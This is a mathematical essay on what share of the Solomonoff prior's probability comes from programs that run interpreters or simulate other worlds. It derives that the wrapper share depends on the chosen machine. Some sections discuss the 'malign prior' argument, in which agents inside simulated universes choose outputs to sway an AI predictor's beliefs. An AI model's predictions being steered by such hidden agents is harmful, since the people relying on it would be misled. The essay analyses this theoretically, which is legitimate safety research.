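# How much of the universal prior falls on simulated programs

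## The question and the mathematics it needs

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior or algorithmic probability, is a probability distribution over everything a computer program can print. You can sample from it by running a general-purpose computer on a stream of coin tosses in place of a program and recording the output. Outputs that a short program can produce turn up much more often than outputs that only long programs can produce, because fewer tosses have to come out right. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a starting point for predicting any sequence of data, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970.

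Some programs in this lottery produce their output indirectly, by running a second program and copying its result, or by computing a whole world and reading the output off part of it. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applied the prior to universes, treating the history of our universe as one long string that a program might print. This raises the question of whether most of the probability of our history comes from programs that compute our physics directly or from programs that compute another world in which somebody simulates ours.

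In online discussions of the prior, many people assume that most of a program's probability comes from simulations of it. They often point to Mark Xu's 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which concerns agents in simulated worlds who try to influence what the prior predicts. In one forum thread, a sceptical commenter asked whether anyone had produced a calculation, a theorem or even a rigorous conjecture showing that most of a program's probability lies in its embeddings inside larger programs. Another participant doubted the claim, because probability falls exponentially with program length and an embedding makes a program longer. The sceptic thought this a good reason, but then noticed a possible reply, which is that the number of programs also grows exponentially with length. The thread also contains rough bit counts for a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, but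 no proofs.

The objection and the reply are both correct but incomplete. Each extra bit halves the probability of a program and doubles the number of bit strings that might be programs. These effects nearly cancel, so the answer depends on the difference between them, which can only be found with exact definitions.

### Programs, weights and the Kraft inequality

We first choose a universal machine U, which can imitate every other machine when given a suitable description. U is the reference machine, and all program lengths are measured on it. Its programs are strings of bits that must form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Gregory Chaitin, who built his 1975 theory of program size on this requirement, calls such programs self-delimiting. The machine reads its input one bit at a time with no end-of-file mark, so the program's own bits must determine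 where it ends.

A program p of length |p| has weight 2^(−|p|), which is the chance that |p| fair coin tosses produce p. The total weight of all programs that print x and then halt is m(x). The length of the shortest such program is K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A toy machine with only five programs, though far too small to be universal, shows how these quantities relate.

| Program | Weight | What it does |
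|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints x |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints y |
| 110 | 1/8 | prints x |
| 1110 | 1/16 | prints y |
| 1111 | 1/16 | runs forever |

Here K(x) is 1 and K(y) is 2. The total for x is m(x) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and for y it is m(y) = 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. The two add up to 15/16, and the remaining 1/16 is the weight of the program that never halts.

The total cannot exceed 1 for any prefix-free set of programs, a result known as the Kraft inequality. Each program corresponds to the event that the coin tosses begin with it. Since no program is the beginning of another, no two of these events can happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Schmidhuber's version uses an alphabet of three symbols (0, 1 and a comma) and gives each program p a weight of (1/3)^|p|, but the reasoning is the same.

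The same argument works inside any branch of the tree of possible inputs. However many programs begin with a string s, their total weight is at most 2^(−|s|), the chance that the coin tosses begin with s.

This already disposes of the crudest form of the reply in the forum thread. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, another forum discussion, works through a good example. Take a program of 1,000 bits and pad it with dead code: a marker G that makes the machine ignore some of its input, plus 1,000 bits of junk. There are 2^1000 ways to choose the junk, so the original program now has an astronomical number of longer copies that all print the same thing. But each copy is 2,000 + |G| bits long, and the copies together weigh

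2^1000 × 2^(−2000−|G|) = 2^(−1000−|G|).

The 2^1000 cancels, leaving only the reduction in weight due to the marker. If G takes ten bits, the padded copies together add about 0.1% to the weight of the original.

The discussion also contains a more general remark, that exponential decay is the mildest penalty on length that any probability distribution over programs could impose. The number of programs grows exponentially with length and their probabilities can sum to at most 1, so the typical long program must have an exponentially small probability. The penalty in the forum thread's objection is therefore not specific to the universal prior, and the objection can't on its own show that embeddings are negligible. The dead-code example shows only that the continuations of a single opening string, however many there are, add no weight beyond that of the opening. A reference machine may have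 many different openings that lead to embedded programs, and some of them may be short.

### What survives a change of machine

Universality makes the prior less arbitrary than the choice of U might suggest. Let V be some other prefix-free universal machine. Since U can imitate V, there is a fixed string c, in effect a compiler or interpreter, such that U run on c followed by p gives the same output as V run on p. Every V-program for x therefore has a counterpart among the U-programs for x that is |c| bits longer. Adding up the weights gives

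m_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|c|) × m_V(x),

and for the shortest programs K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |c|. A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse bounds. This is the invariance theorem: the priors of two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, and the factor does not depend on x. Schmidhuber identifies the constant with the probability of guessing the compiler by chance, and he concludes that the choice of machine is not important.

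If the compilers in both directions are 20 bits long, the two priors can disagree about a string's probability by a factor of up to 2^20, or 1,048,576. A string with probability 2^(−300) on one machine might have anything from 2^(−320) to 2^(−280) on the other. And 20 bits is not much room for a compiler. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a forum post of November 2025, describes a standard way to make a machine description self-delimiting. The description is preceded by its length, and the length is preceded by a row of ones and a zero that show how many bits the length takes. This turns a description of 100 bits into one of 113, and the 13 added bits alone correspond to a factor of about 8,000.

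Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains when "up to a constant" is harmless. If we fix two machines and let the data grow without limit, the difference between the complexities they assign to the data, divided by the data's length, goes to zero. But if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give to that data can be anything. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this dependence on the machine among the theory's well-known problems and notes the usual reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. There are also several proposals for removing the dependence altogether.

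The invariance theorem does not settle whether the embedded programs for x account for most of m(x), meaning more than half, because a factor of a million can change the answer. If they account for a millionth of m(x) on one machine, the theorem still allows them to account for nearly all of it on a machine 20 bits away.

A second difficulty comes from the proof itself. The bound compares the totals m_U(x) and m_V(x) but doesn't determine how either total divides between direct and embedded programs. The U-programs used to prove the bound all have the form "c, then p", where c is an interpreter for V that runs p. So a program that is direct on V corresponds to one on U that is embedded, at least in a broad sense.

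### The coding theorem and its constant

In the toy machine, the shortest program for each output held four fifths of that output's weight. Something similar is true in general, since by the coding theorem m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor that depends on the machine but not on x. Chaitin states this in bits, with K(x) equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of x, up to an additive constant.

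One direction is immediate, because the shortest program contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. The other direction is more surprising, because it rules out a string that has no short program but has so many long ones that their combined weight is large. Here is a sketch of the standard proof.

A helper machine V runs all of U's programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and tallies the weight found so far for each output. Each time the tally for x passes a new power of two, say 2^(−k), V reserves for x an unused code word of k + 1 bits. The code words reserved for x weigh less than m(x) in total, so all the reserved code words together weigh less than 1. By a converse of the Kraft inequality, V can therefore always find an unused code word of the length it needs. The shortest code word reserved for x is at most two bits longer than −log2 m(x). U can imitate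 V after reading a fixed opening string, so x has a program on U that is longer only by that string. Hence K(x) exceeds −log2 m(x) by at most a constant.

The theorem limits the exponential growth that the commenter had in mind. If the constant factor is 2^c, then x has at most 2^(c+j) programs that are exactly j bits longer than its shortest one, because any more would push their combined weight above m(x). At most, the number of programs for x can double with each added bit for a while.

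The coding theorem does not imply that a string's shortest programs hold most of its probability, though a reader could take Schmidhuber's statement that they "dominate" it that way. If c is 20, the theorem allows the shortest program to hold anywhere from a millionth of m(x) to nearly all of it, with longer programs holding the rest. Even if the shortest program for some data computes the laws of physics directly, the theorem allows the embedded programs to outweigh it a million to one. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the shortest program to be direct, since the short program constructed in its proof runs by way of the helper machine V.

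### From prior to predictor

The programs considered so far print a finite string and stop. For prediction, the literature mostly uses monotone machines, which print bits one at a time, never erase one, and may go on forever. Sterkenburg and *A Technical Introduction* both use machines of this kind. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine, fed with coin tosses, *begins* with x. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is the ordinary conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Conditioning on x eliminates the programs whose output has already departed from the data and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

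The conditional probabilities of a 0 and a 1 after x can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Distributions that allow this shortfall are called semi-measures. The coding theorem is also weaker here. Sterkenburg points out that the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x can differ from −log2 M(x) by more than any fixed constant.

We can also write the same prior as a Bayesian mixture, which looks much more like ordinary statistics. We treat every semi-measure that an algorithm can approximate from below as a hypothesis about where the data come from, give each a positive weight, and average them. Conditioning the mixture on data is the same as updating the weights by Bayes' theorem. For example, suppose "all ones" has prior weight 1/8 and "a fair coin" has 1/4, and we ignore all other hypotheses. After ten ones in a row, the first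 still has weight 1/8, while the second has shrunk to 1/4 × 2^(−10) = 1/4096. The predicted probability of another one is then 1025/1026, or about 99.9 percent.

Sterkenburg presents the equivalence as a representation theorem: feeding random bits to universal monotone machines gives exactly the same priors as averaging over these semi-measures with computable weights. *A Technical Introduction* gives an easy proof of one direction. Its universal machine prints nothing until it has read a complete description of some other machine, and then behaves like that machine. A random input therefore in effect picks a machine and then supplies it with random bits. Each machine fed with random bits defines a semi-measure.

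The constants discussed above seem much less troublesome in mixture form. Let a predictor's loss at each step be −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by at most −log2 of that hypothesis's prior weight, on every sequence, however long. If a hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−20), the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 20 bits greater than that hypothesis's. Those 20 bits matter little when predicting a long sequence, but they can decide which of two groups of programs holds more weight.

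The mixture form also hides the share of embedded programs, because a hypothesis in the mixture is a distribution over outputs, and many different programs can produce the same distribution. *A Technical Introduction* weights each hypothesis by the chance that random bits begin with any description of it, so a hypothesis gains from having many descriptions as well as from having a short one. (Unlike the usual weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, these are not invariant up to a constant when the machine changes, and an algorithm probably cannot approximate them from below.) If one machine description yields a distribution directly, and another yields the same distribution by simulating the first, both add to the weight of the same hypothesis. Moving weight from one description to the other changes no prediction, so finding the share of embedded programs requires counting the programs themselves.

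Nobody can compute m(x) exactly by running all the programs. An algorithm can raise its estimate of m(x) as it finds more programs that print x, but it can never confirm that it has found them all, because some that are still running may yet halt. A related limit on prediction goes back to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. A mixture over all computable distributions does learn every computable sequence, so it cannot itself be computable and is not one of the distributions it combines.

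Levin's wider class, the semi-measures that an algorithm can approximate from below, contains its own universal mixtures. A universal prior is therefore one of the hypotheses it averages over, with some positive weight. This is a kind of embedding, but not the kind the forum commenter meant. In the thread, the participant who supplied the bit counts first took "embedding" to mean a short program inside a longer one, then decided that the commenter meant a short program that simulates a possibly longer one.

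## Deciding what counts as an embedded program

On the participant's first reading, an embedding is always longer than the program inside it. On the second, it may be much shorter, and we have to work out its weight case by case. Xu's essay adds a third possibility, in which agents inside a simulated world choose what the program prints, perhaps without running any other program. We can call these cases wrappers, worlds and agents. They can overlap, but a calculation about wrappers usually proves nothing about the other two.

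### Wrappers

A wrapper is an opening string of bits that makes a machine treat the rest of its input as a program for some machine, possibly itself. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, supplies an exact definition. A machine C emulates a machine D through the string x if

C(xy) = D(y) for every string y,

where xy is x followed by y, and the two sides also count as equal when neither computation halts. The compiler c in the invariance theorem is a wrapper in this sense. Wrappers can also be chained: if x takes C to D and z takes D to E, then xz takes C to E.

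The words "for every y" exclude programs that only quote the text of another program, or that run one fixed program stored in compressed form. These contain no wrapper, because changing their last bits would not make them run a different program of our choice.

But the definition puts no condition on D, so it is far too broad. For any string x, let D be the machine that does with y whatever C does with xy. Then C emulates D through x, so the first bit of every program is a wrapper for some machine. Requiring D to be universal hardly helps. Müller points out that if C is universal, then at least one of the two machines we reach by feeding it a 0 or a 1 is universal too. This is because C emulates some other universal machine F through a string that begins with, say, 0. The machine we reach after the 0 then emulates F, and through F it emulates everything else. So for any universal machine,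 at least half of all coin-toss inputs begin with a one-bit wrapper for a universal machine.

We must specify the machine D to make a claim that could be false. The obvious choice is the reference machine U. Then w is a wrapper if U(wy) = U(y) for every y. The shortest program for a string never begins with such a wrapper, because deleting the wrapper would leave a shorter program with the same output.

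However, a wrapper for a different machine can make programs shorter. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu imagines a programming language called python^10. Outside quoted text, each letter or digit must appear ten times in a row, or the language deletes it. Whatever remains runs as ordinary Python. Written directly, the program print('Hello, world!') takes 67 characters, because the five letters of "print" become fifty. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, and quoted text needs no repetition. Writing each letter of "exec" ten times, followed by the ordinary program in brackets and quotation marks, takes 66 characters.

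Using exec saves only one character here, but it saves nine more for every further letter outside quotation marks. A program with 200 such letters becomes 1,756 characters shorter. So the shortest python^10 version of nearly every program uses exec. Xu adds that if the language had no exec, the shortest version of any sufficiently complicated program would begin by specifying an interpreter for another language.

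The exec command is a wrapper for ordinary Python, apart from the closing quotation mark and bracket. The forum thread objects that embedding a program makes it longer. This objection therefore holds when U wraps itself, but not when U wraps a machine better suited to the task. How a program runs can matter even when the output is the same. For example, if python^10 had some security property that Python lacks, the shortest programs would lose it by running through exec.

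### Worlds

Xu uses the Python example to introduce a comparison between universes. A program that predicts what a certain person will type next could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. It could also simulate a different universe where someone has a reason to simulate ours, and read the typing off that simulation. Xu guesses that the whole universe is simpler to specify than the Earth because its initial conditions are simpler, although picking out one person in it takes more bits. If the other universe is simpler than ours, the program that simulates it might be the shortest of all, just as the program that used exec was in the Python example.

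A program that computes a world differs from exec in one respect. The full text of the inner program follows exec, whereas a program that computes a world contains only the laws of that world, its starting conditions and a pointer to where the output should be read. The inner program arises during the run, and its text may be far longer than the outer program. The pointer also does not work like the input to an interpreter. If we change its bits, the outer program reads some other place in its world, which probably contains no simulation. A world is therefore not usually a wrapper in Müller's sense.

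If our universe is computable, a short program can run it by running every program, a few steps at a time. But to print our history, the short program must also specify which program's output to copy. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so specifying one generally takes about n bits, as many as writing it out. A world that runs our universe therefore allows a shorter description of our history only if our universe takes fewer bits to locate in that world than in a list of all programs.

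In a comment that appears in a forum post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wei Dai writes out the lengths to compare. He supposes that our universe and the simulating universe have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions. Writing K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b, the two programs have lengths

direct: K(P) + K(our start | P) + K(pointer to our planet | …)

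simulated: K(P) + K(their start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | …).

The laws add equally to the lengths of both programs, so only the starting conditions and the pointers affect the comparison. The simulating civilisation and its computers add no length, because they develop from the starting conditions without further instructions. Wei Dai's argument also requires the combined weight of such civilisations to be not much below that of civilisations like ours. Comparing the lengths of two programs cannot establish this, because each combined weight is a sum over many programs.

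### Agents

Xu gives an example of a program whose output somebody inside it could choose. The program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. By moving iron about, we could make this program print anything we liked. (Xu notes that the program is complicated and so has very little weight.)

This program doesn't need to run another program inside it. To print the weather record of another universe, it could simulate that universe in full or predict the weather with an approximation that takes little computation. The output would be the same. A world can also contain a simulation of ours without containing any agents, if its laws happen to produce a suitable computer. The familiar story, in which the inhabitants of a simpler universe simulate ours and broadcast the result, involves both a world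 and agents.

With agents, it is also unclear what to compare the embedded program with. It is usually compared with the intended generator, the program we would naturally give for the data, such as the laws of physics plus a camera's location. But the shortest program for the text of a novel may well compute a universe and copy out what somebody in it wrote. That program contains a reasoner who chose the string, and it is also the intended generator.

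One forum discussion addresses this with a rough rule that an intended generator is any program without reasoners who are trying to influence the prior. The novelist poses no problem under this rule, but the classification then depends on the inhabitants' motives. Two programs could run equally populous worlds and print the same bits, yet only one would count as embedded because its inhabitants were trying to influence the prior.

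### The claims as statements

We can now put the loose claim that "most of the probability is in simulations" in forms that could be true or false.

| Kind | Statement | Which strings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | More than half of m(x) comes from programs that begin with a non-empty w such that U(wy) = U(y) for every y | every x |
| World | More than half of the weight of the programs that print our observations comes from programs that compute a simpler universe where something simulates ours | one string, the record of our observations |
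| Agent | A program containing a reasoner who chooses to output x is shorter than the intended generator of x | some x |
| Agent, given data | The world where an agent fakes the data is more probable than the real world | one observer's data |

Each statement also depends on the choice of U.

The sceptic in the forum thread asked about "a given program", which is closest to the wrapper statement. One string for which wrappers hold less than half the weight would refute that statement as it stands. A single favourable string would be enough to prove the agent statement, but that proof would not apply to the record of an ordinary camera.

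In the same forum discussion, the agent statement is the premise of a restated argument by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose reasoning Xu's essay explains. The argument concludes that programs containing reasoners dominate the probability of the strings in question. This does not follow from the premise alone. Suppose the program with the reasoner is three bits shorter than the intended generator, and so has eight times its weight. If eight other direct programs are exactly as long as the intended generator, the direct programs together have nine times its weight, more than the reasoner's eight. Whether the premise holds for any interesting string depends on how many bits each program takes.

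Xu describes the argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim". On this account, the prior is malign if at least one simple universe contains consequentialists (agents who choose actions for their effects) who want to influence ours. Their universe need only be simple compared with the other programs that predict equally well. The claim is about the predictions we would make in our universe, so finding some other string on which reasoners do well would not establish it.

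The last row of the table comes from a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Let A be a limited agent that reasons by Bayes' theorem and has observed O. Let M be an agent with different goals that could exist in a much simpler world. Write q for the real world and q_(M,A) for the world where M simulates all of A's observations in order to influence A's beliefs. Then M is malign with respect to A if

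p(q | O) < p(q_(M,A) | O).

If both worlds predict O with certainty, the observations leave the ratio between them unchanged, and the inequality only compares their prior probabilities. It doesn't establish that either world holds most of the probability, since it could hold with 1 percent for the real world and 2 percent for the fake one. The inequality could also fail for every M even though the fake worlds together far outweigh the real one. If a hundred different agents each have a fake world with half the weight of the real one, the combined weight of the fake worlds is fifty times that of the real one.

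The commenter adds that M will simulate A only if it expects to gain some influence by doing so, which makes the weight of q_(M,A) depend on how A makes decisions. Another participant objects that A cannot simply choose to ignore its own model of the world. Until they settle that, the right-hand side of the inequality is not fully defined.

### What loose definitions let in

Even an exact definition of a wrapper doesn't give us a procedure for finding all the wrappers. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to being a wrapper for U, because that property depends on what the machine does with every possible continuation.

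No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary string is a wrapper for U. Given any program p, we can build a string that first runs p and then, if p halts, treats the rest of the input as a program for U. This string is a wrapper for U exactly when p halts, so an algorithm that could identify wrappers would solve the halting problem.

The share that passes through wrappers is still a definite number, because every string either is a wrapper for U or is not. No algorithm can decide this for every string, but we can often prove it for particular strings, and each wrapper we find raises the lower bound on the share.

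Worlds and agents raise a different problem, because two programs can print the same string while only one of them simulates anything. We therefore have to look at how a program runs as well as what it prints. Only programs that halt contribute to m(x), so we could in principle record every step of each run. But to find a simulated universe in that record, we would need to know what one looks like in bits, and if we may interpret the bits however we like, we can find one in any record.

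David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute shows in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) that even a few point masses moving through a vacuum under their own gravity can be interpreted as a universal computer. He chooses a grid of starting positions and momenta from which no two paths ever cross. He labels each starting point with a starting state of a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and each later point on the path with the state the machine would have reached by that time. Since the paths never cross, no point receives conflicting labels.

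Wolpert offers this as an example of computation in ordinary mechanics that does not need infinitely precise measurement, but gravity only supplies distinct points. Any system that never repeats itself and keeps a trace of where it started would work as well, and whoever writes down the labels has to run the Turing machine to do it. If we count labellings like this one, almost any long run contains almost any program, and the claim that most programs are embedded becomes trivially true.

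The universal prior gives some protection against contrived readings, because a program that prints x has to do its own decoding. A program that simulated the masses and translated their positions by Wolpert's labels would need the rules of the Turing machine in its translator, so it could leave out the masses altogether. But this only prevents a contrived reading from shortening the program that prints x. It doesn't settle whether some other program ran along the way.

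We could accept an interpretation only if a short program can carry it out. This is not enough, since an interpreter for a universal machine can be short and could do all the computing. We would also have to require that the interpretation take much less time than the computation it is meant to find. The share of embedded programs would then depend on both limits, and the prior doesn't set either one.

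### Formal definitions of simulating and running

Every program for x already has a weight, so any rule that sorts these programs into embedded and direct ones gives us the embedded programs' share. We don't have such a rule for worlds and agents.

Wolpert gives a formal definition of one universe simulating another. He divides a universe V into a computer and its surroundings, and lets both evolve in discrete steps according to a function g. V simulates another universe V′ if, for every starting state v′ of V′ and every time T, we can set up V so that its computer's memory ends up holding the state of V′ at time T. In symbols,

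g(t, ω, η)_N = ⟨g′(T, v′)⟩ for every t ≥ τ.

Here ω is the starting state of V's surroundings, η is the starting state of V's computer, and τ is the waiting time. All three may depend on v′ and T, and Wolpert normally requires them to be computable. The subscript N picks out the computer's memory, and the angle brackets mark an encoding of the state of V′.

From this he proves that a universe containing a universal computer can simulate any universe whose evolution is computable. With a slightly stronger assumption about the computer, a computable universe can simulate itself. For any time T, there is a program that has the computer calculate the state of the whole universe at T, including the computer's own state. The calculation always finishes after T. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result about programs that can refer to their own text.

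The definition constrains what the memory finally holds but not how it got there. Wolpert gives an example in which the computer sits idle until time T and then copies down the state of its surroundings. He calls this cheating, and limits it by requiring the computer to stop interacting with its surroundings early on. In an even simpler case, the only computer in V is a memory that never changes. Under the definition as written, this memory simulates every computable universe, because its starting state η may depend on v′ and T, so we can set it to the answer at the outset.

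Wolpert's definition also gives no weights. One universe either can simulate another or it cannot, and "can" means only that a suitable starting state exists. For example, one can build a universal computer in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. If our universe is computable, some starting pattern in the Game of Life simulates it, but that pattern might take as many bits to describe as our physics does. The definition counts this as a simulation however long the pattern's description is, whereas the universal prior gives less weight to longer descriptions.

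He does discuss probability at one point, noting that there are countably infinitely many universes of the kind he considers, so no distribution can give them all the same probability. Much philosophical writing on simulation assumes that one can. The universal prior avoids this problem by giving longer programs less weight.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to define which programs a universe runs. Their wider aim is a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. The central idea is that a universe runs a program if the program's answer makes a difference to the physical state.

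A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the physical state and the outputs of a finite list of programs. An operation called the bridge transform then adds the set of all assignments of outputs to those programs that the physical facts do not distinguish from the true one. If every assignment in the set gives a program the same output, the physical facts have fixed that output, and the program counts as realised.

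Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel show that this overlap is the highest probability the theory allows for the program not being realised, so the program is realised with probability at least 0.6. If the lamp behaved identically for both outputs, the program might not be realised at all.

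The bound is one-sided, so the theory can show that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. A closer look at the physics might reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Kosoy and Appel accept this so that learning more about the fine structure of the world never contradicts an earlier conclusion. It is a serious limitation for estimating the share of embedded programs, because we could at best confirm that a program is embedded, never that it is direct.

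The theory also depends on the agent being uncertain about mathematics. If a hypothesis already fixes a program's output, the program counts as realised, so somebody who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 must conclude that every universe computes that sum. This makes it doubtful whether there is an objective fact about which programs a universe runs. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is part of the physical state, so another agent who is aware of that knowledge should agree about what is realised, but they leave the question open.

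A single probability distribution also cannot express the uncertainty involved. The bridge transform therefore produces a set of measures, and a share calculated from it would generally be a range. They list a counterpart of the Solomonoff prior for their hypotheses as future work.

Wrappers are much easier to weigh. Müller defines the probability that a machine fed with random bits comes to emulate another given machine, and uses these probabilities to define a random walk between machines. The probability that U comes to emulate itself depends only on which strings are wrappers for U and how long they are, so defining it doesn't require interpreting physical states or motives.

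## Calculating the share that passes through an interpreter

This section calculates how much of m(x) belongs to programs that begin with a wrapper for U, a non-empty string w such that U(wy) = U(y) for every y. None of the works discussed so far gives the answer, but it takes only a few lines to derive. Results without a cited source are original calculations from the definitions, not published theorems.

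We can't simply add up the weights of all the wrappers, because they overlap. If e is a wrapper then so is ee, and every program that begins with ee also begins with e. So let E be the set of wrappers that have no shorter wrapper at their beginning. A program that begins with any wrapper begins with exactly one member of E. No member of E is the beginning of another, so the Kraft inequality applies, and the sum

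W = Σ 2^(−|e|), taken over all e in E,

is at most 1. W is the probability that a run of coin tosses begins with a wrapper. We can call it the self-emulation weight of U.

### One share for every output

Take a program for x that begins with a member e of E, and write it as ey. Since e is a wrapper, U(y) = U(ey) = x, so y is also a program for x. In the other direction, we can put any e in E in front of any program y for x, and the result is again a program for x. The wrapped programs for x therefore correspond exactly to the pairs (e, y), and their total weight is

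Σ Σ 2^(−|e|) × 2^(−|y|) = W × m(x).

So the share of m(x) that passes through a wrapper is exactly W, whether x is a single zero or the text of a novel.

Wrapped programs hold the same share, W, of every string's weight, so they hold most of the weight of every string if W is more than one half and of no string otherwise. Seeing the output doesn't change the probability that the program began with a wrapper. The same argument works for the monotone machines used in prediction, where the probability that the input begins with a wrapper and the output begins with x is W × M(x).

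W is always less than 1. The shortest program for x never begins with a wrapper, and it has some positive weight.

Whether W is greater than 0 depends on the meaning of "universal machine". Barmpalias and Dowe (2012) distinguish two meanings in *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*. In the strong sense, U is universal if for every prefix-free machine M there is a fixed string τ such that U(τy) = M(y) for every y. In the weak sense, which other authors call optimality, for each output of M, U only needs a program that is at most a constant number of bits longer than M's shortest program for that output. U's program need not consist of a fixed string followed by M's program.

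Every machine U that is universal in the strong sense has a wrapper. Let M be the machine that requires a 1 as its first bit and then behaves like U. Some string τ makes U imitate M, so U(τ1y) = M(1y) = U(y), and τ1 is a wrapper.

An optimal machine may have no wrappers. *Properties of Optimal Prefix-Free Machines as Instantaneous Codes* (Tadaki, 2010) shows that we can modify any optimal machine so that each string has only finitely many programs, without changing any string's Kolmogorov complexity. We list the machine's programs as they halt and, for each string x, keep only those no longer than the first one found, which always include the shortest. If y is a program for x, a wrapper e would give x infinitely many programs (ey, eey, eeey and so on). The modified machine therefore has no wrappers, and its W is 0.

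### Both sides of the exponential argument

For wrappers, W accounts for both the objection in the forum thread that longer programs are exponentially less probable and the reply that they are exponentially more numerous. A single ten-bit wrapper contributes 2^(−10) to W, or about 0.1%. If E contained 500 different ten-bit wrappers and nothing else, W would be 500/1024, or about 49%, even though the penalty on each is severe.

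We should also count programs wrapped more than once. Strip members of E from the front of a program until none is left, and call the number removed its depth. The programs for x with depth exactly n have total weight

W^n × (1 − W) × m(x).

The weights at all depths, from 0 upwards, add up to m(x), because 1 + W + W² + … = 1/(1 − W). Programs can be nested to any depth, but their combined weight is finite. If W is 1/1000, only a millionth of the weight is at depth two or more. If W is 0.9, about 35% is at depth ten or more.

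The calculation depends on the requirement that no program be the beginning of another, and *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) shows what goes wrong without it. For each positive whole number k, a program p has a padded copy that is about log2 k bits longer and prints the same string. That copy has a weight of about 2^(−|p|)/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the copies of p have infinite total weight. If programs did not have to mark their own ends, the reply in the forum thread would completely defeat the objection.

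The requirement means we have to write k in a form that shows where it ends. A simple way to do this takes about 2 log2 k bits, so each copy's weight falls to roughly 2^(−|p|)/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so all the copies together weigh only about 1.64 × 2^(−|p|).

### Two machines with the same probabilities

We still don't know how large W is, and the prior doesn't determine it. We can see this by choosing a whole number k and building two machines out of U.

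Machine V reads its input in blocks of k bits. It discards blocks until it reads one that is all ones, then runs U on the rest of the input. If the input comes from coin tosses, an all-ones block eventually appears with probability 1, and U then receives fresh coin tosses. So m_V(x) = m_U(x) for every x.

After discarding a block, V returns to its initial state. For each of the 2^k − 1 blocks b that contain a zero, V(by) = V(y) for every y, so b is a wrapper. The first block is one of these with probability 1 − 2^(−k), so W for V is at least that large. Müller uses the case k = 1, in which V(0y) = V(y) and V(1y) = U(y), to establish a technical property of his random walk between machines.

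Like V, machine V′ runs U after reading k ones, but these must be the first k bits of the input. Otherwise V′ runs forever and prints nothing. Hence m_V′(x) = 2^(−k) × m_U(x) for every output x. The total weight of a universal machine's outputs is always less than 1. As Barmpalias (2017) notes in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, dividing the weights by their total gives a proper probability distribution, though the undivided weights have the advantage that an algorithm can approximate them from below. After this division, the probabilities for V′ are the same as those for U and V.

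Wrappers for V′ are rare because every one begins with k ones. Let w be a wrapper and let p be a shortest program on which V′ halts. V′ also halts on wp, so wp begins with k ones. If w had fewer than k bits, it would consist only of ones, and p, which also begins with k ones, would have the form wq for some shorter string q. Then V′(q) = V′(wq) = V′(p), so V′ would halt on q, contradicting the choice of p as a shortest such program. So w has at least k bits, the first k of them are ones, and W for V′ is at most 2^(−k).

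| k | Share through wrappers on V | Share through wrappers on V′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 50% | at most 50% |
| 7 | over 99.2% | under 0.8% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% |

With k = 7, wrapped programs hold nearly all the weight of every string on one machine and almost none on the other, although the two machines give the same probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is also the same on both machines, K_U(x) + k, because the shortest program for x on each is k ones followed by U's shortest program for x.

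We therefore cannot prove, for all universal machines, that most of the weight lies in wrappers or that most of it lies outside them. Even knowing the normalised probability and the complexity of every string would not let us prove either claim.

Discarding a block arguably doesn't count as running an interpreter, because V only skips some bits and simulates nothing. We can change V so that whenever it reads a block containing a zero, it starts a complete interpreter for its own rules and runs the remaining input on that. Each further such block then adds another layer of simulation. The outputs and program lengths stay the same, so for k = 7 at least 99.2% of the weight now passes through a working interpreter. On average, a program on this machine goes through at least 127 layers before it reaches U.

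Machine V also shows that the gap allowed by the coding theorem can occur. On V, the shortest program for any string x contributes at most a fraction 2^(−k) of m(x), which is less than a millionth for k = 20. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) mentions that a string could have a high probability because it has many long descriptions. On V, every string gets nearly all of its probability from longer descriptions, although the theorem still guarantees that it has a short one.

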